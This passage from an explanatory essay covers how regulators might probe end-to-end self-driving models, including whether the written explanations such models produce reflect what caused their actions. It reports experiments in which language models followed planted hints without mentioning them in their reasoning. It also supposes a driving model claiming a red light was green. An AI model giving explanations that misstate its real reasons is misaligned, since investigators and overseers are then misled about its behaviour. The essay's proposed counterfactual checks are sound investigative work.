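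Outsiders can't do these reruns because they don't have the software or the logs. But NHTSA can legally require companies to answer specific questions, and it could ask for the results of specified reruns. A company could then publish a short table of what the car did under each change without releasing its recordings or code. NHTSA would still have to trust the company to run the tests honestly, but giving a false answer to a precise question is riskier for a company than describing a defect vaguely.

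### Written explanations from driving models

End-to-end systems may have no readable probabilities or weights, but some developers now offer another kind of evidence. Nvidia's driving model Alpamayo-R1, for example, generates a written explanation along with its planned path. In a case like the school bus violations, the explanation "the bus is about to leave" would indicate a false prediction, while "the bus is loading, but the lane needs clearing" would indicate a wrong priority.

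That assumes the explanation describes what caused the action, which there is good reason to doubt. In experiments on general language models, researchers added hints to questions, such as a note suggesting that a particular answer was right. The models often switched to that answer without mentioning the hint in their written reasoning. A driving model might similarly follow the cars in the next lane through a red light but write that the light was green. An investigator who trusted this explanation would blame the car's perception and miss that the model was relying on the other cars.

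Training a model so that its explanations agree with its paths wouldn't remove the problem, because both could depend on the same image without the explanation influencing the path. A better check is to keep the image the same, change "the light is green" to "the light is red" in the explanation, and see whether the planned path changes. Engineers can also keep the light the same and hold the neighbouring cars still. If the path responds to the cars but not to the edited text, the explanation is not the cause of the action, and investigators should give it little weight.
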